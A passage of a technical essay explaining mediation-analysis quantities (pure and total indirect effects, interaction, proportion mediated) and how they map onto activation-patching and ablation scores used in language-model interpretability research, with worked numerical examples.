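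The reference interaction was much less stable. With birth weight fixed at normal, the four components were 46%, 5%, 3% and 46% of the total effect, so the two interactions together made up 8%. With birth weight fixed at low, the two interactions made up −69% (95% confidence interval −397% to 260%), although the data and the fitted model were the same. The mediated share stayed at 48.7% because it doesn't depend on the fixed value. SAS presents the analysis only as an illustration, but the change shows why a percentage "due to interaction" needs a stated reference value.

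### Assigning the interaction or reporting it separately

Epidemiologists usually count the mediated interaction as part of the mediated effect. The *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* (2024) defines the percentage mediated as the total indirect effect (TIE), which is the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction, divided by the total effect (TE). The argument for this definition is that the mediated interaction exists only because the exposure changes the mediator, so returning the mediator to its unexposed value removes it. The definition also makes the shares of the TIE and the pure direct effect (PDE) add up to 100%.

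The mediated interaction also disappears if the exposure stops acting by other routes, so the total direct effect includes it. According to Igelström and colleagues, definitions of direct and indirect effects generally add up to the total because one or more of them include the interaction. Counting the interaction in the indirect effect suits researchers who want to know how much of an effect they would lose by blocking the mediator. Those who want to know what effect the mediator has without the exposure need the pure indirect effect (PIE).

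Alternatively, researchers can report the interaction separately. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object that researchers often treat it as a statistical nuisance, even though it can correspond to a recognizable biological process. One of their examples compares reversible with irreversible damage.

Acid reflux can inflame the esophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In a simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. Because the cancer requires both reflux and inflammation, the whole effect is mediated interaction. A high dose of radiation, by contrast, can permanently damage the ovaries or testes. This damage can cause infertility even after the radiation is gone, so the whole effect is pure mediation.

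By the usual convention, the mediated share is 100% in both diseases, but they call for different treatment. Removing the cause after the damage has occurred still prevents the cancer but not the infertility. The same mediated share can therefore describe two different mechanisms. Ikram and VanderWeele expect many real diseases to combine the two processes, perhaps with reversible damage at low exposure and irreversible damage at high exposure. Their examples are hypothetical, however, and don't show how common mediated interaction is.

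Reporting the interaction separately has drawbacks. Readers get three numbers instead of one, and these can't be read as parts of a whole when the interaction is negative, as in the OR model, where the shares are 100%, 100% and −100%. Part of the effect can also be counted twice. The 2024 guide reports an overall percentage due to interaction alongside the percentage mediated, and both include the mediated interaction. This is why the direct, mediated and interaction percentages in the SAS example (45.9%, 48.7% and 8.1%) add up to 102.7%.

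In studies of people, separating the mediated interaction from the pure effects also requires the assumptions needed to estimate Y10 and Y01. In a language model, it takes one more run per pair of prompts. Researchers who have already measured a head's total indirect effect (TIE) can patch in the other direction to get the pure indirect effect (PIE), then subtract the PIE from the TIE to get the interaction. The case for reporting the interaction is therefore stronger for neural networks than for epidemiology.

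### Adding two pure effects

The two meanings of "natural indirect effect" make one algebraic mistake easy. The equation

total effect = natural direct effect + natural indirect effect

is correct if the natural indirect effect is the TIE. Under Pearl's definitions, the right-hand side is PDE + PIE, which equals TE − INT. For the invented head, this sum is 4 instead of 10. It is 0 for the AND model and 20 for the OR model.

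*CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up vision-language models by discarding the image tokens that least affect the model's answer. It defines a token's direct effect as the change in the outcome when the token is present but the mediators keep the values they would have without it. The indirect effect is the change when the token is absent but the mediators have the values they would have with it. Both changes are measured from the outcome with the token absent and the mediators at their values without it, so they are the pure direct effect (PDE) and the pure indirect effect (PIE). The paper mistakenly states that the total causal effect "equals their sum", and the appendix repeats the equation. This holds only if the token's direct and indirect routes do not interact.

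The error probably barely affects the method's performance. Zheng and colleagues choose tokens with a score based on gradients, which estimate how the output responds to small changes. The score doesn't use the two effects separately. Removing the mediation analysis from the method lowered its average result on ten benchmarks only from 63.2 to 63.0. But the error matters for anyone who uses the equation to interpret the effects as shares of a token's importance.

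A related problem arises from using the sum of pure effects as the denominator. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes an earlier study by Albert and Nelson that divided each path's effect by the sum of such effects, and notes that this sum generally differs from the total effect. For the invented head, this method would give 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%, compared with 10% from the PIE and 70% from the TIE. It would give 50% in the OR model, and in the AND model the share would be undefined because the denominator is zero.

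Readers can check for the mistake by looking at which runs a paper subtracts. If the direct and indirect effects both subtract Y00, their sum leaves out the interaction. In a correct two-way split, the same mixed run appears in both effects with opposite signs and cancels out, as Y10 does in (Y11 − Y10) + (Y10 − Y00).

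## When the proportion mediated fails

The proportion mediated is an indirect effect divided by the total effect. There are two indirect effects, so there are two proportions, PIE / TE and TIE / TE. In the smoking example, these are 2/18 = 11% and 8/18 = 44%. Most epidemiologists mean TIE / TE when they refer to the proportion mediated.

Many researchers calculate the ratio from linear regressions. Let c be the coefficient of the exposure when they regress the outcome on the exposure alone, and c′ its coefficient after they add the mediator. Let a be the effect of the exposure on the mediator, and b the effect of the mediator on the outcome with the exposure held fixed. Then:

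proportion mediated = ab / (ab + c′) = ab / c = 1 − c′ / c

If the effects are linear and there is no interaction, the three expressions agree and ab is both the PIE and the TIE. They no longer agree when there is interaction or the scale is nonlinear, but the ratio can mislead even when every relationship is linear.

### A ratio for judging surrogate endpoints

Preacher and Kelley (2011), in *Effect Size Measures for Mediation Models*, trace the ratio to a 1975 article by the sociologists Alwin and Hauser. Medical statisticians wanted it for evaluating surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements used in place of a slower outcome. A trial of a heart drug may have to run for years before enough patients have heart attacks, so researchers would like to judge the drug by an earlier measurement, such as LDL cholesterol. In 1992, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed judging a surrogate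 by how much of the treatment's effect it explains, calculated as 1 − c′ / c. If adjusting for cholesterol reduces the drug's coefficient almost to zero, cholesterol accounts for nearly all of the drug's benefit.

Critics objected that this "proportion" can be negative or exceed 100%, and that few trials are large enough to measure it precisely. In 1998, Buyse and Molenberghs suggested instead dividing the treatment's effect on the final outcome by its effect on the surrogate (c / a). But Preacher and Kelley point out that this ratio leaves out b, so a surrogate with no effect on the outcome could still score well.

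Epidemiologists kept using the proportion mediated. Rijnhart and colleagues reviewed 174 observational studies from 2015 to 2019 and found that 65 reported it, while only six reported any other measure of effect size. It was most common in studies that used the most modern methods, those of causal mediation analysis, where 19 of 23 reported it.

Cheng, Spiegelman and Li (2021) give a typical application in *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion*. A trial in Eswatini had found that early access to HIV drugs kept more patients in care for a year. Using data on 1,731 participants, Cheng and colleagues estimated that about 40% of this effect passed through regular clinic visits in the first six months.

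### The share that an intervention would remove

A health ministry may want to know something else. If a program gave everyone normal blood pressure, how much of the effect of smoking would disappear? The answer is the proportion eliminated, which uses the controlled direct effect at the level m that the program would bring about:

proportion eliminated = (TE − CDE(m)) / TE

With blood pressure fixed at normal, the effect of smoking falls from 18 points to 7, so the program eliminates 11/18 = 61% of it. The proportion mediated is lower, at 44%, because it measures the effect of a treatment that cancels only the rise in blood pressure due to smoking. The program would also protect smokers who would have had high blood pressure even if they had quit.

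The program would lower smokers' risk from 24% to 12% and quitters' risk from 6% to 5%. The 11 points are the difference between these two reductions, not the number of heart attacks the program would prevent. The result also depends on m. If everyone had high blood pressure, the effect of smoking would rise to 22 points, and the proportion eliminated would be −22%.

In a language model, researchers measure the proportion eliminated when they set a head's output to zero in both the clean and the corrupted run. For the invented attention head, doing so reduces the prompt's effect from 10 to 4, so the proportion eliminated is 60%. The proportion mediated for the same head is 10% or 70%.

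### Effects with opposite signs

Suppose an exposure raises an outcome by 5 points through the mediator and lowers it by 4 points directly. The total effect is 1 point, so the proportion mediated is 5/1 = 500% and the direct share is −400%. The shares still add up to 100%, but neither can be interpreted as a portion of the total effect.

A proportion mediated below 0% or above 100% always means that the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Its size depends on how nearly the two effects cancel, not on how large either one is. An indirect effect of +5 and a direct effect of −4 give 500%, and so do effects of +50 and −40. If the indirect effect stays at +5 and the direct effect changes to −4.9, the proportion rises to 5,000%.

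Statisticians call this pattern suppression or inconsistent mediation. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood showed in 2000 that mediation and suppression involve the same calculation, the change in a coefficient when researchers add a third variable to a regression. The exposure's coefficient shrinks toward zero in ordinary mediation, but in suppression it moves away from zero or changes sign, as it does here from 1 to −4. The history of the debate in *Total-Effect Test May Erroneously Reject So-Called "Full" or "Complete" Mediation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a typology with a third name for the pattern, competitive mediation.

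*Definition, Identification, and Estimation* (Vancak and Sjölander, 2025) describes a medical case with hypothetical figures. HIV drugs save lives directly, but they may also cause deaths by worsening risk factors for heart disease. Suppose doctors need to treat four patients for one to benefit overall, but would need to treat only two if the drugs acted by the direct route alone. The total benefit is then 25 percentage points and the direct benefit is 50, which leaves an indirect effect of −25. Doctors need to know that the side effect halves the benefit, and the proportion mediated, −100%, hardly conveys that.

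Direct and indirect effects can almost cancel in real data. In *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown*, one characteristic of the parents had a direct effect of −0.18 on a measure of their children's emotional well-being and an indirect effect of +0.20. The total effect was 0.02, so the proportion mediated would have been about 1,000%. The study instead reported an indirect-to-direct ratio of −1.11, which at least shows that the two effects are similar in size and opposite in sign.

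Two mediators can also cancel each other out. *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness* examined how awareness that AI may disrupt design work relates to people's competence at design innovation. A focus on achieving gains accounted for 26.8% of the total effect, and a focus on avoiding losses accounted for −25.5%. If the researchers had treated the two as a single mediator, they would have found a mediated share of about 1% and might have concluded that motivation hardly mattered.

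### A total effect near zero

The ratio can also be useless even when researchers have measured the indirect effect well. Suppose the indirect effect is 2.0 ± 0.1 and the total effect is 0.2 ± 0.3. The best estimate of the ratio is 2.0/0.2 = 1,000%. But the data are also compatible with total effects of 0.5, 0.01 and −0.1, which give ratios of 400%, 20,000% and −2,000%, respectively. The total effect could also be zero, in which case the ratio is undefined.

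*Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* estimates how much of the effect of environmental exposures on liver health passes through a dietary index. For GGT, a liver enzyme, the total effect (−0.0019) and the indirect effect (−0.0033) were both small and uncertain. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives 174%, but the paper reports a share of 38.1%, because the researchers calculated the ratio separately for many plausible sets of values and then summarized the results. The 95% interval, from −65.6% to 77.1%, doesn't include 174%. GGT also had the largest share of the six outcomes, ahead of liver fat at 4.4%, so ranking the outcomes by share would put one of the least informative results first. The researchers advise caution about this result.

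The proportion mediated can be unreliable when the total effect is zero, weak or imprecise, even if confounding is well controlled. Carter, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, tested methods that use randomly inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment, which can avoid bias from unmeasured confounders. In simulations with continuous outcomes, the methods estimated the direct effect, the indirect effect and the proportion mediated without bias, even when confounding distorted ordinary regressions. But when the true total effect was zero, the estimated proportion was implausible, and when the total effect was weak or imprecise, both the indirect effect and the proportion had large standard deviations. Carter and colleagues recommend considering whether to continue with a mediation analysis if there is no evidence of a total effect.

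Baron and Kenny's classic 1986 procedure turns this advice into a rule that researchers stop if the total effect is not statistically significant. Han and colleagues prove that the rule can reject genuine mediation. This can happen when the direct and indirect effects oppose each other or when only the indirect effect is significant. It is therefore sensible to require a total effect clearly different from zero before reporting the ratio, but this requirement is a poor test of whether mediation exists.

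One defense of the ratio is that researchers seldom look for mediators of an effect they haven't established. *LiMA*, a paper on a method for finding molecular mediators, makes this point and considers it a more serious limitation that the direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. It recommends looking at the two effects separately.

### How much data the ratio needs

*A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures* (Mackinnon, Warsi and Dwyer, 1995) simulated three normally distributed variables under 64 combinations of parameter values, with sample sizes from 10 to 5,000, and repeated each simulation 500 times. According to Preacher and Kelley, this research showed that the proportion mediated is unstable in samples of fewer than about 500 people. The ratio of the indirect to the direct effect needs about 5,000 people to be stable, because its numerator grows as its denominator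 shrinks.

Cheng and colleagues used simulations to compare the proportion mediated with the indirect effect, repeating each setting 5,000 times. They simulated studies of 150, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 people for continuous outcomes, and studies of 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 people for yes-or-no outcomes that affected 3% of the unexposed. The true proportion mediated was 5%, 20% or 50%, and the total effect was small, medium or large. They measured bias by the median because a few extreme estimates could have dominated an average.

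With 150 people, a continuous outcome and mediator, a small total effect and a true proportion of 50%, the typical estimate of the proportion was 14% too low in relative terms, while the typical estimate of the indirect effect was only 5% too low. Both errors almost vanished when the total effect was large. With 500 people, the bias in the proportion was under 4% in every setting with a continuous outcome and mediator. For yes-or-no outcomes, the bias was usually above 30% with 1,000 people or fewer, and became negligible only at about 5,000 people or 200 cases of the disease.

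Individual estimates could be far off even when bias was small. With 1,000 people, a small total effect and a true proportion of 50%, the standard formula gave 98% of the actual variance for the indirect effect but only 44% for the proportion. Researchers who relied on the formula would have thought their estimate of the proportion was much more precise than it was.

Many published studies are too small by these standards. In the review by Rijnhart and colleagues, the median sample size was about 430 people overall and 326 among studies using traditional methods. Samples of this size can produce an uncertain ratio even without other problems. Preacher and Kelley analyzed surveys of 432 high school students in Colorado, asking whether students who valued achievement misbehaved less because they were less tolerant of deviance. The total effect was clearly different from zero, and the direct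 and indirect effects had the same sign, but the 95% interval for the proportion mediated ran from 46% to 136%, around an estimate of 73%.

### What the difference method estimates under interaction

Researchers who calculate the indirect effect as c − c′ assume that the exposure has the same direct effect at every value of the mediator. In the smoking example, however, smoking adds 7 points to the risk at normal blood pressure and 22 points at high blood pressure. A linear regression without an interaction term averages these two effects into one coefficient, c′, with more weight on a blood pressure group if it contains many smokers as well as many quitters.

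The weights therefore depend on how many smokers the researchers recruit. Here are the results for three large studies of the same population, assuming no confounding:

| Smokers in the study | Unadjusted c | Adjusted c′ | c − c′ | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 18 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 16% |
| **50%** | 18 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 31% |
| **90%** | 18 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 42% |

In all three studies, the PIE is 2 points and the TIE is 8 points, but c − c′ falls between them and gets closer to the TIE as the proportion of smokers rises. A researcher could therefore more than double the "mediated share" by changing the proportion of smokers recruited, even though smoking's effects on the body stay the same. More data would not fix this, because these figures contain no sampling error.

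The simulations by Carter and colleagues also included interaction. The difference method and its genetic counterpart both gave biased estimates of direct effects, and the bias grew with the interaction. The bias was typically larger in the ordinary regressions than in the genetic analyses.

Rijnhart and colleagues found that only 17 of the 174 studies assessed whether the exposure and mediator interact. Eight of the 17 found a statistically significant interaction, but only two of those eight included it in their effect estimates. The check was least common among studies using traditional methods, where five of 123 made it, compared with nine of the 23 studies using causal mediation analysis.

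An earlier review, *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* (Liu, Ulbricht and colleagues, 2016), covered 13 studies that used causal methods. Six allowed for interaction, and the two that reported results both with and without it found little difference. In one of them, the effect of obesity on heart disease through blood pressure was a ratio of 1.13 without the interaction and 1.10 with it, where 1 means no effect.

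This is some evidence that ignoring interaction can be harmless, but two studies are too few to tell how often it is. The eight positive results among 17 are also inconclusive, since researchers may test for interaction mainly when they suspect it. Cheng and colleagues leave interaction out of their simulations, arguing that few interactions have been replicated in public health. But the evidence they cite concerns interactions between exposures and background characteristics, not between exposures and mediators.

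### Risk differences and odds ratios

The effects in the smoking example so far have been differences in risk. Studies of yes-or-no outcomes often use odds instead, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 24% corresponds to odds of 0.24/0.76 = 0.32. Logistic regression, the standard method for such outcomes, works with the logarithm of the odds.

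The four outcomes in the smoking example were Y11 = 24%, Y10 = 16%, Y01 = 8% and Y00 = 6%. Converting them to other scales changes the proportion mediated:

| Scale | TIE / TE | PIE / TE |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference in risk** | 44% | 11% |
| **Difference in log odds** | 32% | 19% |
| **Odds ratio minus 1** | 50% | 9% |

Each person's risk is the same whether effects are measured as differences in risk or in log odds, but the relative sizes of the steps from 6% to 16% and from 16% to 24% differ between the two scales. This is because the logarithm stretches differences between small odds and compresses those between large ones. The amount of interaction also depends on the scale, making up 33% of the total effect for risks but 12% for log odds.

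Odds ratios cause a further problem for the difference method, because adding a mediator to a logistic regression can change the exposure's coefficient even without confounding. c and c′ are then no longer comparable, and the three expressions for the proportion mediated give different values. *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis* tested them in simulations with a continuous mediator. When half the people had the outcome, ab / (ab + c′) was almost unbiased, while ab / c was about 3 percentage points too high and 1 − c′ / c was about 4 points too low.

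Errors of this size would rarely change a conclusion, and researchers often avoid the problem by studying rare outcomes, for which odds and risks are nearly equal. In the HIV trial from Eswatini, about 23% of the patients dropped out of care, too many for that approximation to hold. Correcting the error raised the proportion mediated from 41% to 44% in one analysis and from 39% to 42% in another. The choice of scale makes a larger difference in the smoking example, where each of the three values of TIE / TE is correct for its own scale.

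### When the signs agree

Some researchers and software developers restrict the proportion mediated to the cases in which it is easiest to interpret. Carter and colleagues say that one can calculate it when the total, direct and indirect effects all have the same direction. Similarly, the function for the proportion mediated in Cheung and Cheung's (2023) R package *manymome* returns a value only if all the effects share a sign.

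The proportion mediated can be useful. If the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, the ratio lies between 0% and 100%, and a large total effect keeps its denominator away from zero. The ratio also doesn't depend on the units of the outcome, which helps when those units are unfamiliar. Preacher and Kelley, who doubt that the ratio is worth estimating, concede that researchers had no better alternative for a long time. They add that it should still be reported with the total effect, because 90% of a tiny effect may matter less than 60% of a large one. A share close to 100% also doesn't rule out other mediators, which may overlap with the first.

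The smoking example meets both conditions. Smoking quadruples the risk of a heart attack, from 6% to 24%, and the direct and indirect effects are positive in both their pure and total versions. But the proportion mediated is still 11% or 44%, depending on which indirect effect is in the numerator.

Checking the signs ensures that each proportion lies between 0% and 100%, but the two can still differ by INT / TE, which can be as large as 100 percentage points when every effect is positive. The ratio has a single clear meaning only if the interaction is also small compared with the total effect, as it was in the infant mortality data from the SAS manual.

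## What each patching score measures

Language model researchers use both versions of the proportion mediated, PIE / TE and TIE / TE. They also use scores that leave out the corrupted run, average two experiments, or replace the pathway's value with a constant.

To compare these scores, take the invented attention head again, but add 2 points to each of its outcome scores. The model might favor the right name by 2 points on any prompt, for example because that name is more common. The four runs are then:

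| | Pathway clean | Pathway corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the model clean** | Y11 = 12 | Y10 = 5 |
| **Rest of the model corrupted** | Y01 = 3 | Y00 = 2 |

The effects are the same as before: TE = 10, PIE = 1, TIE = 7 and INT = 6.

### Restoring a pathway and removing it

The two basic scores need three runs each:

denoising recovery = (Y01 − Y00) / (Y11 − Y00) = PIE / TE = 10%

noising loss = (Y11 − Y10) / (Y11 − Y00) = TIE / TE = 70%

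Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a pathway is sufficient to restore the behavior, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the total effect is positive, the values mean the following:

| Value | Denoising recovery | Noising loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0** | The clean pathway lowers the score of the corrupted run | The clean run scores higher with the pathway corrupted |
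| **0** | The clean pathway changes nothing by itself | The clean run loses nothing |
| **1** | The clean pathway brings back the full clean score | The clean run falls to the corrupted score |
| **Above 1** | The patched run scores higher than the clean run | The patched run scores lower than the corrupted run |

Values above 1 can be valid. A denoising recovery above 1 means the total direct effect is negative, so once the pathway is clean, making the rest of the model clean lowers the score. A noising loss above 1 means the pure direct effect is negative.

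A pathway can have a recovery of 1 even when the behavior also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the neuron brings back the whole behavior, because its clean value already incorporates the head's output and both words. Restoring only the head brings back none of it, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". The neuron's recovery is therefore 1 and the head's is 0, although corrupting either one in the clean run destroys the behavior.

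### The average of both directions

Some researchers patch in both directions and report the mean. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, did this with models that other developers had fine-tuned, or trained further for particular tasks. They trained add-on modules that make such a model report whether fine-tuning had made it safer or riskier. They then paired models that had changed in opposite directions, asked both the same question, and copied activations from one (the donor) into the other (the target). Their outcome score m was the log probability of "safer" minus that of "riskier", and their recovery rate was:

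R = (m patched − m target) / (m donor − m target)

If the corrupted run is the target, R is PIE / TE. If the clean run is the target, R is (Y10 − Y11) / (Y00 − Y11), which equals TIE / TE. Yoshida and colleagues swapped the roles and averaged the results over both directions, ten pairs of models and 50 question templates. For one pair and one question, the mean of the two directions is:

(PIE + TIE) / (2 × TE) = (PIE + INT / 2) / TE

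For the invented head, this is (10% + 70%) / 2 = 40%.

The numerator is the pathway's Shapley value. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is its share of a joint payoff, calculated by averaging what the player adds over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the pathway and the rest of the model, and the payoff is the total effect. The pathway adds the PIE if it becomes clean first and the TIE if it becomes clean second.

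This average suits the experiment by Yoshida and colleagues, where neither model is naturally the clean one, because swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" exchanges the two ratios but leaves their mean unchanged. However, the mean does not show the interaction, so the AND and OR models both get 50%.

Researchers may also compute something close to this average without intending to. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied the connections, or edges, through which an added vector makes a model refuse requests or comply with them. They defined an edge's indirect effect as its PIE, the change in a corrupted run's outcome score when that edge alone carries its clean value. Their largest model had 195,865 edges, too many to patch one at a time, so they used an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It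 takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the score responds to a small change in the edge's value, averages it over ten points between the two runs, and multiplies that average by the difference between the edge's clean and corrupted values.

Suppose the score follows the equation from the section on interaction, Y = Y00 + PDE × r + PIE × p + INT × r × p. The gradient with respect to p is PIE + INT × r, which averages PIE + INT / 2 as r and p rise together from 0 to 1. For the invented head, EAP-IG would give about 4 points, while the PIE is 1 point. Real networks don't follow this equation exactly, so the estimate could differ from both values.

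### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a circuit, researchers keep it clean and corrupt everything else. Cheng and colleagues write the resulting score as:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the score of the full model, m(C) is the score with only the circuit clean, and m(∅) is the score with an empty circuit, where everything is corrupted. They credit the formula to earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues. Faithfulness is the denoising recovery with the circuit as the pathway, so it measures PIE / TE. The remainder, 1 − faithfulness, is the total direct effect divided by the total effect.

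Corrupting the circuit and keeping everything else clean gives the noising version. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, report both scores for every circuit, calling them F and N:

F = PIE / TE and N = TIE / TE, so N − F = INT / TE

They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and called a circuit faithful if F was at least 85%, a threshold from Hanna and colleagues (2024). A circuit of 8,000 edges that carries the effect of a vector that suppresses refusals had F = 87% and N = 99.7%, which implies an interaction of about 13% of the total effect. A circuit of 3,403 edges that helps build the model's internal signal for sycophancy, or flattering agreement with users, had F = 82% and N = 59.5%. Although its F is similar to the first circuit's, its interaction is about −22%, so the circuit restores more of the signal than its removal destroys.

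Cheng and colleagues also measured the faithfulness of the circuit's complement, meaning all the edges outside the circuit, and found values near zero. The complement's faithfulness is (Y10 − Y00) / TE, which equals 1 − N, so a circuit at their 85% threshold has an N close to 100%.

The two scores can be much further apart. Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted heads in GPT-2 small while it ran on clean prompts from the indirect object task. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Corrupting only the 118 heads outside the known circuit lowered it by 1.44, and corrupting only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. If the run with all heads corrupted is the baseline, F = (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 61% and N = 4.75 / 3.68 = 129%. N exceeds 100% because the outside heads push the model toward the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. Vaidvanathan and colleagues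 call the 1.44 itself "faithfulness", so a perfect circuit scores 0 on their scale.

Faithfulness can also be negative. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports −0.85 for a GPT-2 circuit that was found and tested on indirect-object sentences involving three people. On the scale above, that circuit leaves the model further from the right answer than no circuit would.

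### Scores without a corrupted run

In their 2022 study of the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's logit difference with the full model's and did not subtract a corrupted score. Expressed as a share, their comparison is:

share of the clean score = Y01 / Y11 = (PIE + Y00) / (TE + Y00)

For the invented head, this score is 3/12 = 25%, although the denoising recovery is 10%. A pathway that did nothing would still score Y00 / Y11 = 2/12 = 17%, rather than 0.

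In the indirect object task, the omission probably matters little, because Y00 should be close to zero. Figures from Vaidvanathan and colleagues fit this: corrupting all the heads removed 3.68 points, and the model's mean score is about 3.56. On other tasks, Y00 can be large. If a model scores 10 on the clean prompt and 9 on the corrupted one, an empty circuit gets 90%.

A related score uses the size of the gap between circuit and model, whatever its direction:

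symmetric score = 1 − abs(Y11 − Y01) / Y11

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used this form for five kinds of arithmetic problems. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, circuits with 5% of the edges scored above 80% on most tasks, both before and after fine-tuning. The lowest score was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning. They concluded that circuits can be identified even in a model that performs a task poorly. But the formula doesn't subtract what an empty circuit would score, so you can't tell from these percentages alone how much the selected edges contribute. The paper's choice of outcome score, KL divergence, also needs explaining. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If it were measured against the full model's own output, the full model would score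 0 and the formula would divide by zero.

The symmetric score equals Y01 / Y11 when the circuit falls short of the model, but it penalizes circuits that overshoot. This addresses a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda describe as unsolved. Some heads work against the right answer, so a circuit can appear to recover all of the behavior with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones. KL divergence also penalizes deviations in either direction, but it measures output changes unrelated to the task as well.

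Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, combine the absolute gap with a corrupted baseline. For one pair of prompts, their score is:

proportion explained = 1 − abs(Y11 − Y01) / abs(Y11 − Y00)

When there are many pairs, each of the two gaps is averaged across them before dividing. The score can fall below 0% but can't exceed 100%. If the model scores 12, the corrupted run scores 2 and a circuit scores 14, the circuit's faithfulness is 120%, its symmetric score is 83% and its proportion explained is 80%.

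A baseline can also be too easy to beat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that if a model is usually right and confident, corrupting its input makes its prediction error very large, so even a poor explanation removes most of the error and scores close to 100%. They suggest using the error of a uniform guess as a better baseline in such cases.

### Knockouts with zero or a mean

Many researchers replace the pathway's output with a constant m, either zero or the average over a set of prompts, rather than a value from a corrupted prompt, and record how far the clean score falls. Wang and colleagues found that zero gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output, so they used averages over three-name prompts. An average removes whatever varies between those prompts, such as the particular name a head copies, and keeps whatever they share,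 such as the fact that the head is copying a name. They avoided averages over the original prompts because those all repeat a name, and the average would have kept that information.

A knockout of this kind does not measure the PIE or the TIE, because m is generally not the value that the pathway takes on the corrupted prompt. It gives one half of a controlled effect. Let Y(1, m) and Y(0, m) be the scores of the clean and corrupted runs with the pathway fixed at m. The part of the total effect that disappears is:

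TE − CDE(m) = (Y11 − Y(1, m)) − (Y00 − Y(0, m))

The usual experiment measures only the first bracket. The second requires a matching knockout on the corrupted prompt, which researchers seldom report. With the invented head set to zero, the model scores 7 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one. The knockout lowers the clean score by 12 − 7 = 5 points, or 50% of the total effect. The proportion eliminated is 60%, because the knockout also raises the corrupted score by 1 point.

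The error can be much larger. Suppose the total effect is 10, and a head adds 5 to the logit of "Mary" on every prompt. Knocking out the head lowers the clean score by 5, which looks like half of the total effect. But it also lowers the corrupted score by 5, so the difference between the prompts is still 10. The proportion eliminated is zero because the head, though it affects the model's output, has nothing to do with the behavior under study.

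Noising avoids this problem. If m is the pathway's value on the corrupted prompt, then Y(0, m) = Y00, the second bracket is zero, and the single knockout equals the TIE.

### One head, nine scores

Here are the results for the invented head, with m = 0 for the knockouts:

| Score | Formula | Runs | Effect it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Denoising recovery, or faithfulness with a baseline** | (Y01 − Y00) / TE | 3 | PIE / TE | 10% |
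| **Proportion explained** | 1 − abs(Y11 − Y01) / abs(TE) | 3 | PIE / TE, unless the patched run overshoots | 10% |
| **Share of the clean score** | Y01 / Y11 | 2 | PIE mixed with the baseline | 25% |
| **Symmetric score** | 1 − abs(Y11 − Y01) / Y11 | 2 | The same, with overshooting penalized | 25% |
| **Average of both directions** | (PIE + TIE) / (2 × TE) | 4 | Shapley value / TE | 40% |
| **Single knockout, relative to the clean score** | (Y11 − Y(1, m)) / Y11 | 2 | Half of a controlled comparison | 42% |
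| **Single knockout, relative to the total effect** | (Y11 − Y(1, m)) / TE | 3 | Half of a controlled comparison | 50% |
| **Proportion eliminated** | (TE − CDE(m)) / TE | 4 | Controlled effect | 60% |
| **Noising loss** | (Y11 − Y10) / TE | 3 | TIE / TE | 70% |

### Patching and ablation without interaction

The gap between 10% and 70% comes from the interaction, but patching and ablation can disagree even without an interaction. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a simplified model in which each component contributes independently to the outcome score by addition. The sign of the score determines which of two answers the model selects.

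Patching a component's clean value into the corrupted run changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts. Deleting the component from the corrupted run changes the score by its contribution on the corrupted prompt alone. In general, neither change limits the size of the other. For example, patching a component that contributes 5 points on both prompts leaves the score unchanged, but deleting it lowers the score by 5 points.

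Khemais also gives an example of the reverse. In its simplest version, two components each contribute 1 point on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one, so the total scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component into the corrupted run raises the score to 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting either one from that run raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

The effects in this example are additive, so denoising and noising agree that each component accounts for 1.5 of the 3 points between the prompts, or 50%. Knocking out one component on the clean prompt alone lowers the score by 1 point, or 33% of the gap. Knocking it out on both prompts changes the scores to 1 and −0.5, which shrinks the gap from 3 to 1.5. That is a 50% reduction, which matches denoising and noising, as it would in any additive model.

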